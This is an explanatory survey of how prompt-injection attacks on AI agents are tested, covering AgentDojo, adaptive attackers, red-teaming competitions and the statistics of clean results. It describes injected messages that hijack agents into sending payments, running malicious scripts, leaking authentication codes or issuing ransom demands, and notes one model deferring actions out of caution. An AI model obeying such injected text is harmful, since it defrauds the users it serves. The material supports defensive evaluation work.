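AgentDojo provides simulated environments for agents, which Dioptra leaves the evaluator to supply. Its first version, from 2024, has four environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Together they give agents 74 tools. The environments hold made-up data that an agent's actions can change. For example, if the agent sends a payment, the payment appears in the account's history.

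Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives

40 × 6 (workspace) + 21 × 5 (Slack) + 20 × 7 (travel) + 16 × 9 (bank) = 629 security cases.

In one of AgentDojo's bank cases, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The data has placeholders where an outsider could realistically control the content, and the attack module fills them with text. The standard attack is written as an important message from the user, with instructions to do the attacker's task before the original one. The agent opens the file, reads the message along with the bill, and either ignores the message or sends the money.

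Two short programs then check the account, one to see whether the agent paid the bill and the other to see whether money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker goal openly, as a user's request. This helps to distinguish an agent that resists the attack from one that is unable to carry out the goal.

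AgentDojo reports three figures: the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, provide a good example of why all three matter. They tested several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
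|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Attack detector | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Tool filter | 73% | 56% | 7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 86% | 67% | 28% |

Attacks succeed about equally often against the detector and the tool filter. But the detector halves the agent's usefulness even when nobody is attacking it, because it stops the agent whenever it mistakes harmless text for an attack.

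The tool filter makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside data. An agent that only has to summarise emails will then have no tool for sending them, so an injected instruction to send one fails. The filter doesn't help when the user's task and the attacker's need the same tools, as when both involve making a payment. Debenedetti and colleagues found this in 17% of their cases. The filter also fails when the agent can't plan its tools in advance, for instance because one result determines what it must do next.

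An agent may also appear secure because it hesitates to act. In tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under AgentDojo's default instructions. The researchers read the logs and found that the model often put off financial actions when details were missing. They therefore told it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification, so that the test would measure its resistance to the attack more than its caution. A customer might reasonably want that caution, but it doesn't protect an agent from an injection that gives every detail.

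### Defences that work in only some tests

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, later used AgentDojo to test 13 models in all four environments. They planted the same malicious text either in the result a tool returned or in the tool's description, which the agent reads before choosing a tool.

The location made little difference on average, with attack success rates of 37.5% for results and 31.5% for descriptions, but it made a large difference for individual models. Google's Gemini-3-Flash had a rate of 8.8% with the text in the result and 74.6% with it in the description, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had 54.9% in the result and 6.8% in the description. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order depending on the location, so a buyer comparing two models could easily have picked the worse one for their own situation.

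The location of the attack also mattered for defences. In tests with three models in the bank environment, repeating the user's request reduced attack success from 18% to 10% when the attack was in a tool result. When it was in a tool description, the success rate was 51% without the defence and 55% with it. A tool filter stopped every attack in both places, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 65% to 27%.

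Testing only tool results understated a model's worse rate by 9.1 percentage points on average, but Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that. The median was 1.4 points, so these findings don't mean that most models have a large hidden weakness. Sakib and colleagues also tried only two locations and essentially one type of malicious text.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, April 2026) presents a platform that makes it easier to run such comparisons across different benchmarks. The platform has four modules. The benchmark module supplies the user's instruction, a document and the attacker's task. The attack module turns the attacker's task into text and inserts it at the beginning, middle or end of the document. The defence module passes on the model's response or a refusal, and the evaluator module scores both the useful work and the attack. Researchers can also connect the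 defence module to another testbed, such as AgentDojo.

The main experiment covered nine setups (eight defences and an undefended model) on 13 datasets, with three kinds of attack and with none. That makes 468 combinations, and many of the averages hide large differences. For example, when a detector called DataSentinel was used, the model's score fell only from 100% to 99% on a set of questions about short passages, but from 54% to 13% on questions that required reading long documents, even though there was no attack to detect.

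Geng and colleagues then tried the same defences on other researchers' benchmarks. PISanitizer, which tries to remove injected text from a document, reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 42% to 7%. On WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, the rate was 37% without it and 38% with it. Another defence, PromptArmor, reduced the rate from 42% to 6% on AgentDojo but left it at 37% on WASP. Someone who had tested either defence only on AgentDojo would have overestimated how widely it worked.

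Part of this difference may come from the tests rather than the defences. For WASP, the researchers gave the model a single saved page and had GPT-4o judge the response, whereas AgentDojo lets the agent act and then checks the data. But without a defence, attacks succeeded at similar rates on the two benchmarks, so WASP's attacks weren't simply stronger. PISanitizer also comes from Geng's own earlier work, so Geng had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

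### Where testbeds break

Small design errors can spoil a testbed's results. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that in several AgentDojo tasks, the attacker's text replaced information the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so the agent couldn't pay the bill correctly even if it ignored the attacker. In a Slack task, the agent had to send someone a summary, but the scoring program failed an agent that sent the right summary if it also sent that person another message. After the researchers corrected such errors, the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

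They found a worse problem in another testbed, Agent Security Bench. It gave agents attacker-controlled tools even if the agents hadn't selected them, and counted any use of these tools as a successful attack. When agents could choose their own tools, attack success fell from 74% to 9%. The tools also returned the same answers whatever the agent asked, and the scoring checked only whether the agent had called the right ones. Some models got perfect scores for usefulness by calling every tool at every step.

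Open code makes such faults easier to find and fix. The U.S. AI Safety Institute fixed bugs and removed poor tasks in its version of AgentDojo, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, and AgentDojo's maintainers adopted most of the fixes. The institute also added attacks that steal large amounts of data, and later used its version to test how well agents resist new attacks.

A testbed without bugs can still be unrealistic. The first version of AgentDojo doesn't cover a user who gives an agent several tasks over time without clearing its memory. In that situation, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until a later task gives the agent the tools the attack needs.

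The attacks are also limited to those someone has thought of. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed five benchmarks and found that all used template attacks that weren't designed for the particular task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote seven new templates that disguise the attacker's instruction as harmless background information. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, these raised the total attack success rate against PromptArmor from about 8% to about 72%.

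Some attacks contain no instruction. Geng and colleagues put false facts in documents that a model used to answer questions. Without a defence, the model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time. With seven of the eight defences, it still did so between 44% and 82% of the time, because the documents contained no command for the defences to detect. The eighth, a detector, stopped nearly all of these attacks, but with it in use the model scored zero on the same questions even when there was no attack.

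Finally, results from different setups are hard to compare, even when they come from the same testbed. Researchers have published at least four attack success rates for GPT-4o without defenses under AgentDojo's standard attack. Debenedetti and colleagues measured 47.7%, Geng and colleagues 42%, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues 57.7%. The UK AI Security Institute measured 31.4% in its adaptation of AgentDojo, using the same GPT-4o snapshot as Debenedetti and colleagues.

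The mix of cases may explain some of this. AgentDojo has grown since 2024, and *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 cases in version 1.2.1. All 320 additional cases are in the workspace environment, raising its share of the total from 38% to 59%. In tests by Sakib and colleagues, attacks succeeded less often there than elsewhere, so the newer version should tend to produce a lower overall rate. But the mix can't be the whole explanation, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the 949 cases and got the highest figure of the four.

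The setups could also differ in the code that connects the model to its tools and in the exact wording of the attack. In the original study, an attack message that addressed GPT-4o as "Claude" succeeded about half as often as one that called it "the model". A developer who quotes an AgentDojo result should therefore state the task version, the agent's code and the text of the attack. Anyone choosing between two defences should run both in the same setup instead of comparing figures from separate papers.

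## Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

Running two defences in the same setup still isn't a good test of either one if the attacks are older than the defences. A developer can build a defence that stops exactly those attacks, but a real attacker who finds they no longer work will try something else.

A claim that a system resists attack is therefore a claim about the strongest attacker the threat model permits. Suppose the email agent's developer claims that it resists anyone who can place one email in the inbox and try ten wordings. If one such attacker succeeds too often, the claim is false, however many others fail. Let A be the set of permitted attackers and ASR(a) the attack success rate of attacker a. The rate that matters is then

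ASR* = max over all a in A of ASR(a)

A static test measures ASR(a) for one or a few attackers who wrote their emails in advance. None of these rates can exceed the maximum, ASR*, so apart from sampling error, a static test can only understate ASR* and overstate the agent's resistance.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has plenty of computing power and, in their strictest tests, knows how the defence works. This is the usual assumption in computer security. A developer may reasonably claim protection against fewer attackers, but then has to say which ones the claim leaves out.

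According to *PIPETTE* (2026), machine-learning papers have used "adaptive" for attackers who know the defence, while the security community has used it for attackers who refine an attack by trying it on the target repeatedly. Knowing the defence may not help much on its own. In *RATION* (2026), a paper about a defence of that name, the researchers tailored one attack to the defence by hand and didn't revise it after seeing the results. It succeeded less often than the benchmark's ordinary static attack.

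### CAISI's hijacking study

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of how much attackers' adaptation matters for a single model. The study used AgentDojo to test an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the time, this model was among the most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks, and it was much more resistant than the previous version.

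CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace environment and tested them on the rest. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

Because the red team tested on held-out tasks, the 81% can't come from fitting the attacks to particular user requests. The team developed the new attacks only for the workspace, but they also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so a real attacker might succeed without knowing much about the environment. Both percentages are for the best of several attacks, which inflates them slightly, but not by enough to explain a 70-point difference.

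CAISI also compared five attacker goals, including some that it had added to AgentDojo:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a stranger a two-factor authentication code
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day
- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting them and demanding a ransom

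The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely between goals. The average also gives every goal equal weight, although stealing the contents of a hard drive does far more harm than sending an unwanted email. The malicious script succeeded often and had severe consequences, since someone who can run a program on the user's computer can go on to do many other things. Stealing the files worked less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because the harm would be so large.

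### Repeated attempts

Most tests, including AgentDojo's, try each attack once. But a model's answers vary between runs, so an attacker who fails can send the same email again and may succeed. CAISI therefore tried each of the five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

A simple formula predicts a much larger rise. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

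P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If every task had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the probability of all 25 attempts failing would have been 0.43^25, which is less than one in a billion. The success rate after 25 attempts would therefore have been almost exactly 100%.

CAISI's 80% therefore means that the tasks differed greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack's chance of success on each attempt is 95%, 90%, 70%, 30% and 0% for the five tasks, an average of 57%. After 25 attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99.9% for the first four tasks and still 0% for the last, so the average is 80%. Many other combinations would also fit, and the differences could lie partly in the users' requests as well as the attackers' goals.

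The general reason is that P(k) rises steeply when p is small and then flattens out. For a task with p at 30%, 25 attempts already make success nearly certain, so a higher p would add almost nothing, while a task near zero stays near zero. Unequal tasks therefore always have a lower average after repeated attempts than equal tasks with the same starting average.

An evaluator should therefore either repeat the attempts or estimate p for each task and apply the formula to each estimate, rather than to an average rate. The tasks with low rates deserve the most attention, since even a p of 1% gives a 22% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts.

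Repeating one email 25 times is still a static attack. An attacker who rewrites the email after each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

### Defences that failed against new attacks

Researchers working on image classifiers learned this earlier. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study of image defences that were reported to be highly robust against fixed attacks but failed once researchers adapted the attacks to them. In 2020, another group broke thirteen defences whose designers had already used adaptive tests. The 2020 result is more worrying because those designers had done what the 2018 study recommended and still missed the weaknesses.

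Designers of defences for language models mostly went back to testing against fixed attacks. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight injection defences they tested, as *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get around a model's safety training). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the group's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

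The group used three kinds of automated attack and a competition for human attackers that drew over 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited a fault in the scoring.

Repeating the user's request halved the attack success rate against GPT-4o in the tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, but it worked poorly against the adaptive attack. On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence and against another that marks which text the model should trust. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate was 2% for static attacks and 96% for the adaptive attack. Three of four attack detectors failed more than 90% of the time,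 and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

An "adaptive" attacker may be one that revises its attempts or one that has information about the defence, and tests of a defence called MELON show the effect of each. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls. An automated search with no information about MELON beat it 76% of the time, and one with full details of how it worked beat it 95% of the time. Most of the attackers' success therefore came from trying and revising, although information about the defence closed most of the remaining gap to 100%.

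These attackers had generous resources, and perhaps few criminals would go to such trouble. AutoDojo, which Ma and colleagues built on AgentDojo and a newer set of environments, partly addresses this concern by giving its attacker much less to work with. The attacker doesn't know which defence the agent has, sees only whether an attack succeeded, and gets six rounds of revision. It must also find a single text that works across different user requests, since someone who posts a fake hotel review can't know who will read it.

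The researchers tested ten defences, mainly on five models. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, PIGuard stopped every static attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against another filter, DataFilter, rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. With Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%. A weak attacker can find some of what a static test misses, but how much depends on the model.

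Detection also depends on the user's request. PIGuard missed 17.3% of attacks when the user had specified exactly what to do, and 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to outside content, for example by telling the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. An attacker can add an ordinary-looking item to such a list, so the detector has nothing suspicious to find.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences and an undefended model, using the most successful attack of each kind for each defence. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second small model, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher, making the average increase across the two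 models 15.8 points. But they measured the static rates on 420 cases and the adaptive rates on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable, since running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, avoided this problem by using the same 1,024 tasks throughout. They started mostly from real attacks found on live websites. They first replayed each attack unchanged against agents running on seven models. If it failed, a program revised it and tried again, up to 64 attempts in total.

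| Model | Attack replayed unchanged | After up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

The static test gave the wrong safety ranking as well as the wrong safety levels. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look about equally safe in the middle column and Claude Sonnet 5 looks less safe than either, but Sonnet 5 was by far the hardest to break with revised attacks. A buyer who compared the models on the static test alone could have picked one of the easiest to break.

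The middle column shows how often these models obey attacks of the kind found on websites between September 2025 and September 2026, so it is still relevant to claims about indiscriminate attacks that nobody has tuned to the agent.

### A public competition

Another way to find strong attacks is to pay a lot of people to look for them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer.

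Participants hijacked every model at least once, with 8,648 successful attacks in total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability, measured by a science test, was only weakly related to resistance. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace for each model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

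The 0.5% figure would mislead anyone worried about a determined attacker, because its denominator includes beginners' failures and trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. Participants found at least one working attack against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to target. Real attackers would usually know less. But the rates are averages over all participants, so the best attacker could exceed them, and ASR* depends on the best attacker. Effort was also uneven, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack.

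After the competition, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the less robust models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasises this one-way pattern. Participants could reuse an idea that had worked on one model against others, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. But that wouldn't obviously explain why attacks transferred mostly one way.

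An evaluator who can only run a static test should therefore use attacks that succeeded against the most robust model available. Attacks that worked on weak models may all fail against a strong one even if it is not secure. Even a good collection goes out of date. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report in November that attacks from this competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

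### Limited claims and weak attackers

Some researchers respond by narrowing their claims. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (October 2026) trained models to behave as if an injected instruction weren't there. With Google's Gemma model, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the agent completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. *RAISED* restricts its claim to static attacks and describes resistance to adaptive ones as an open question.

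This claim is legitimate, and it is useful for an agent that faces mostly mass-produced attacks. Readers may overlook the restriction, however, because it appears in the body of the paper but not in its title or abstract.

Dhouib and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, using another group's program. In most of their tests, the program never got any signal that it was making progress, so it had nothing to learn from. They did not report this as a success for the defence because, they argued, a failed search is no evidence of robustness against adaptive attacks. That may be slightly too strict, since the failure of a search known to break similar defences would be some evidence, but a program that gets no such signal has hardly tested the defence.

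Attackers can be weak for other reasons. In *MetaPI* (2026), one GPT model had a success rate of only 29% as an attacker because its safety training made it refuse to write injections. In Ma's tests on GPT-4o-mini with DataFilter, the best of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when all had the same budget as AutoDojo, compared with 12.6% for the static attack. An evaluator who ran only one of those earlier attacks would have reported an adaptive test in which the defense looked stronger than it did in the static test.

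The November study by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows that a model can resist every attack from weaker attackers and still be hijacked by a stronger one. They tested models on 100 scenarios, with the developer's external defences switched off. When three weaker Gemini models did the attacking, with a limit of 150 queries per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, it resisted in 87, and when the limit rose to 320 queries, it resisted in only 66.

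The rise from 13 successes to 34 is also larger than the repeated-attempt formula predicts. If each query had the same independent chance of success, 13% after 150 queries would imply about 26% after 320, and less if some scenarios were harder than others. The larger rise fits an attacker that improves with more queries, though with only 100 scenarios, chance could explain part of the difference. The injected goals were harmless tool calls, chosen to measure whether the model follows outside instructions at all, so the rates don't directly apply to thefts or ransom demands.

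For image classifiers, researchers have a way to grade the attacker. Cinà, Rony and colleagues, in *AttackBench* (2025), tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks with the same maximum number of queries. They record how a classifier's accuracy falls as the attacker may make larger changes to an image, and measure the area under this curve. A smaller area means a stronger attack. They then combine all the attacks, taking the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image, and use that as the best known result. An attack's grade, which they call its optimality, is

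(ρ·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − area for the best known result)

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the size of change at which the combined attacks fool the classifier on every image. An attack that never succeeds has an area of ρ·ε₀ and scores 0, while one that matches the best known result on every image scores 1. For example, if ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 2, then ρ·ε₀ = 1.8. If the best area is 0.6 and the attack's area is 1.2, the score is (1.8 − 1.2)/(1.8 − 0.6) = 0.6/1.2, or 50%.

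*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that a well-known attack called APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Details such as the number of restarts can cause such differences. An evaluator using the second library could easily have called a classifier robust when the first library's version of the attack would have broken it.

The grades are relative to the attacks the researchers included, so finding a better attack would lower all of them. They also cover only gradient-based attacks on images. For attacks on agents, the closest equivalent is a comparison under equal budgets, like the one in AutoDojo. An evaluator can at least try the attacker on something like DARPA's "test dummies" first.

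### Comparing adaptive results

Adaptive tests are less useful than fixed benchmarks for comparing defences. When every defence faces a different attack, a difference between two scores may be due to the attacks rather than the defences. Nasr and colleagues say their own figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences.

Two tests of the PIGuard detector gave very different results. In one, the attacker broke it 71% of the time, while AutoDojo's attacker broke it 28.0% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. The first attacker saw the detector's confidence score after each try, but AutoDojo's saw only whether it had succeeded. The agents also ran on different models. Both figures can be correct for their own threat models.

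Comparisons within one paper can also mislead. *RATION* optimises attacks against its own defence but not against the rival ones, and warns that the rivals may therefore look safer than they are. Less scrupulous researchers could do the reverse and optimise attacks only against rival defences.

Outsiders often can't repeat adaptive tests. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most researchers share neither their code nor their attacking models, out of a reasonable fear of misuse, so others can't run those attacks on new models. The only reproducible open-source attacker they found succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios in their tests.

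A compromise is to fix the attacking program and its budget but let the attacks vary. AutoDojo does this, so it is a benchmark with an adaptive attacker. The score measures resistance to that program, and developers may gradually tune their defences to it, as with any benchmark. Evaluators should also run the static attacks and report the higher attack success rate for each defence, because AutoDojo's rate was sometimes lower. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most published attack success rates still come from fixed sets of attacks.

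### Defences that cover a whole class of attacks

Detectors and training depend on recognising attacks, so an attacker can always look for one that won't be recognised. Other defences limit what the agent can do after reading outside text. One approach tracks where each piece of information came from and keeps untrusted information from affecting important decisions. For example, a rule might let the email agent send messages only to addresses that the user typed. However persuasive a malicious email is, the agent then can't send a security code to an address in that email.

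Ma and colleagues tested two defences of this type, CaMeL and ROPE. They argue that rewording an attack can't defeat either defence if that defence's rules are correct. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in their tests. Several of these researchers, including Ma, created ROPE, so independent tests of it would be welcome.

The guarantee depends on the rules, and strict rules make the agent less useful. CaMeL caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. ROPE reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, but a rule that is too permissive would let an attack through. Rules are hardest to write when the user lets the agent decide what to do based on outside content. If the user asks the agent to do whatever an online to-do list says, the rule must either block most of the list or allow whatever its author wrote.

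A rule about actions also doesn't protect against false statements. If an email gives the wrong time for a meeting, a summary of it can still be wrong. In tests by Geng and colleagues, false facts similarly got past most of the defences.

For image classifiers, a certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a given image will alter its label. The simplest case is a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the results to determine the margin by which the correct label leads its rival. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the margin can shrink by at most ε·Σ|wᵢ|, which happens when every pixel moves as far as allowed in the worst direction. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε is 8/255 (about 0.031) and the absolute weights add up to 20. The margin can then shrink by at most 0.63, so an image with a margin of 0.9 keeps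 its label under every permitted change, including those that no attack has tried.

Modern classifiers have many layers, and a verification program may have to carry such bounds through all of them. The bounds typically become looser with each layer, so the program may fail to certify an image that is safe. The share of certified images is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give only an upper bound. If attacks leave 70% of the images correctly labelled and a program certifies 40%, robust accuracy is between 40% and 70%.

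A certificate covers only the changes it specifies, so one for small pixel changes doesn't apply to a sticker on a stop sign. Nasr and colleagues note that cryptographers similarly define security against all attackers who satisfy a stated assumption, usually a limit on computing power. Such an assumption is hard to state for the emails an attacker might write, because they can contain any text and small changes in wording can have large effects. For agents, restricting the actions an email can lead to is an easier way to get a guarantee than trying to cover every possible email.

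## What a clean result proves, and how many trials it takes

Few systems come with a proof that no permitted attack works, so safety claims more often rest on a clean result, a test in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the email agent's developer claims that it sends a security code to an outsider in fewer than 1% of attacked tasks, and an evaluator runs 100 such tasks without a failure. A true rate of 1% would produce this result 37% of the time, so 100 tasks aren't enough to establish the claim.

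### The rule of three

Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of independent trials. As with repeated attacks, the probability of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

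p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, and the formula is known as the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same calculation when a trial finds no case of a particular side effect.

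AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all of them, the exact upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or about 0.57%. That is about 5,700 failures per million uses like those tested. To support the claim about the email agent, the evaluator needs 299 attacked tasks without a failure. If the attacker can try ten wordings per task under the threat model, each trial must include all ten.

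The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new contrast agent (a substance that makes scans clearer) that 167 patients received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, but the old agent had caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. A doctor who took 1.8% as the new agent's risk might reject it for no good reason. Winkler, Smith and Fryback instead assumed at the start that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, and calculated a limit of 0.11% from the same 167 patients.

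An evaluator could use the previous version of the email agent as a starting point in the same way. But a developer with a product to sell may choose a flattering assumption, so a report that relies on such an assumption should also give the plain 3/n limit.

### How far a clean result shifts the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The method compares two hypotheses, a higher failure rate p_u and a lower one p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower:

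Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the initial odds on the higher rate by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. A Λ₀ of 1 is no evidence either way, and a Λ₀ near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate. Kaur usually sets the lower rate at half the higher one, because halving is the improvement safety reports claim most often.

If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts are fairly strong evidence for the lower one. The probability of a clean result is 0.99^458, or 1.0%, under the higher rate and 0.995^458, or 10.1%, under the lower. Someone who began with even odds should now consider the lower rate about ten times as likely as the higher.

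If a system's failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 clean prompts are very weak evidence of which it is. The probability of a clean result is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower. The ratio is 0.77, so someone who started at even odds would now give the higher rate a 44% chance. Even if the alternative were a system that never fails, the ratio would fall only to 0.59.

The number of prompts required rises about tenfold each time the rates fall tenfold:

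| Clean prompts needed to | Higher rate 1% | Higher rate 0.1% | Higher rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds twofold towards half that rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Put the 95% upper limit below the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

These shifts apply only to the two rates in the comparison. A system with a 0.5% failure rate would fail about twice on average in 458 prompts, so a clean result is surprising at that rate too. It favours a rate of 0.01% over 0.5% by a factor of about 9.5. An evaluator who reports a "tenfold shift towards safety" should therefore name both rates.

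The size of the shift needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur derives the threshold Λ₀ ≤ 1/(L·O₀), where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and O₀ is the initial odds that the model is unsafe. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers a bad release 100 times worse than a delay needs evidence that lowers those odds at least a hundredfold.

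For very rare failures, no affordable benchmark is large enough. With 100,000 prompts, an evaluator can't achieve even a twofold shift if the higher rate is below about 14 in a million. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such failures. An evaluator can sometimes count a more common event instead, such as the email agent starting to follow a hidden instruction. They would then need evidence of how often this leads to a stolen code.

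Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more prompts. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench has only enough prompts for a 23% chance.

### Tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

The same reasoning applies to testbeds and red teaming. Let q₁ be the probability that a procedure produces a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it does so in an acceptably safe one. If n independent trials produce no failure, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptably safe is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

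Suppose a red team's campaign would hijack an unsafe agent 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single unsuccessful campaign then multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by nine (0.9/0.1). A fixed benchmark on which an unsafe agent fails 0.1% of prompts and a safe one fails 0.05% needs about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much.

A high attack success rate doesn't guarantee a good test. If the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against both agents, the ratio is 1 whether it fails (0.1/0.1) or succeeds (0.9/0.9), so neither result helps tell which agent the team faced. If the rates are 90% and 85%, even five unsuccessful campaigns shift the odds less than the single campaign in the previous example.

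An attack can succeed against a safe system if the request is harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a perfectly safe model might answer. Of ten requests in the category of political activities, they judged that complying with only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

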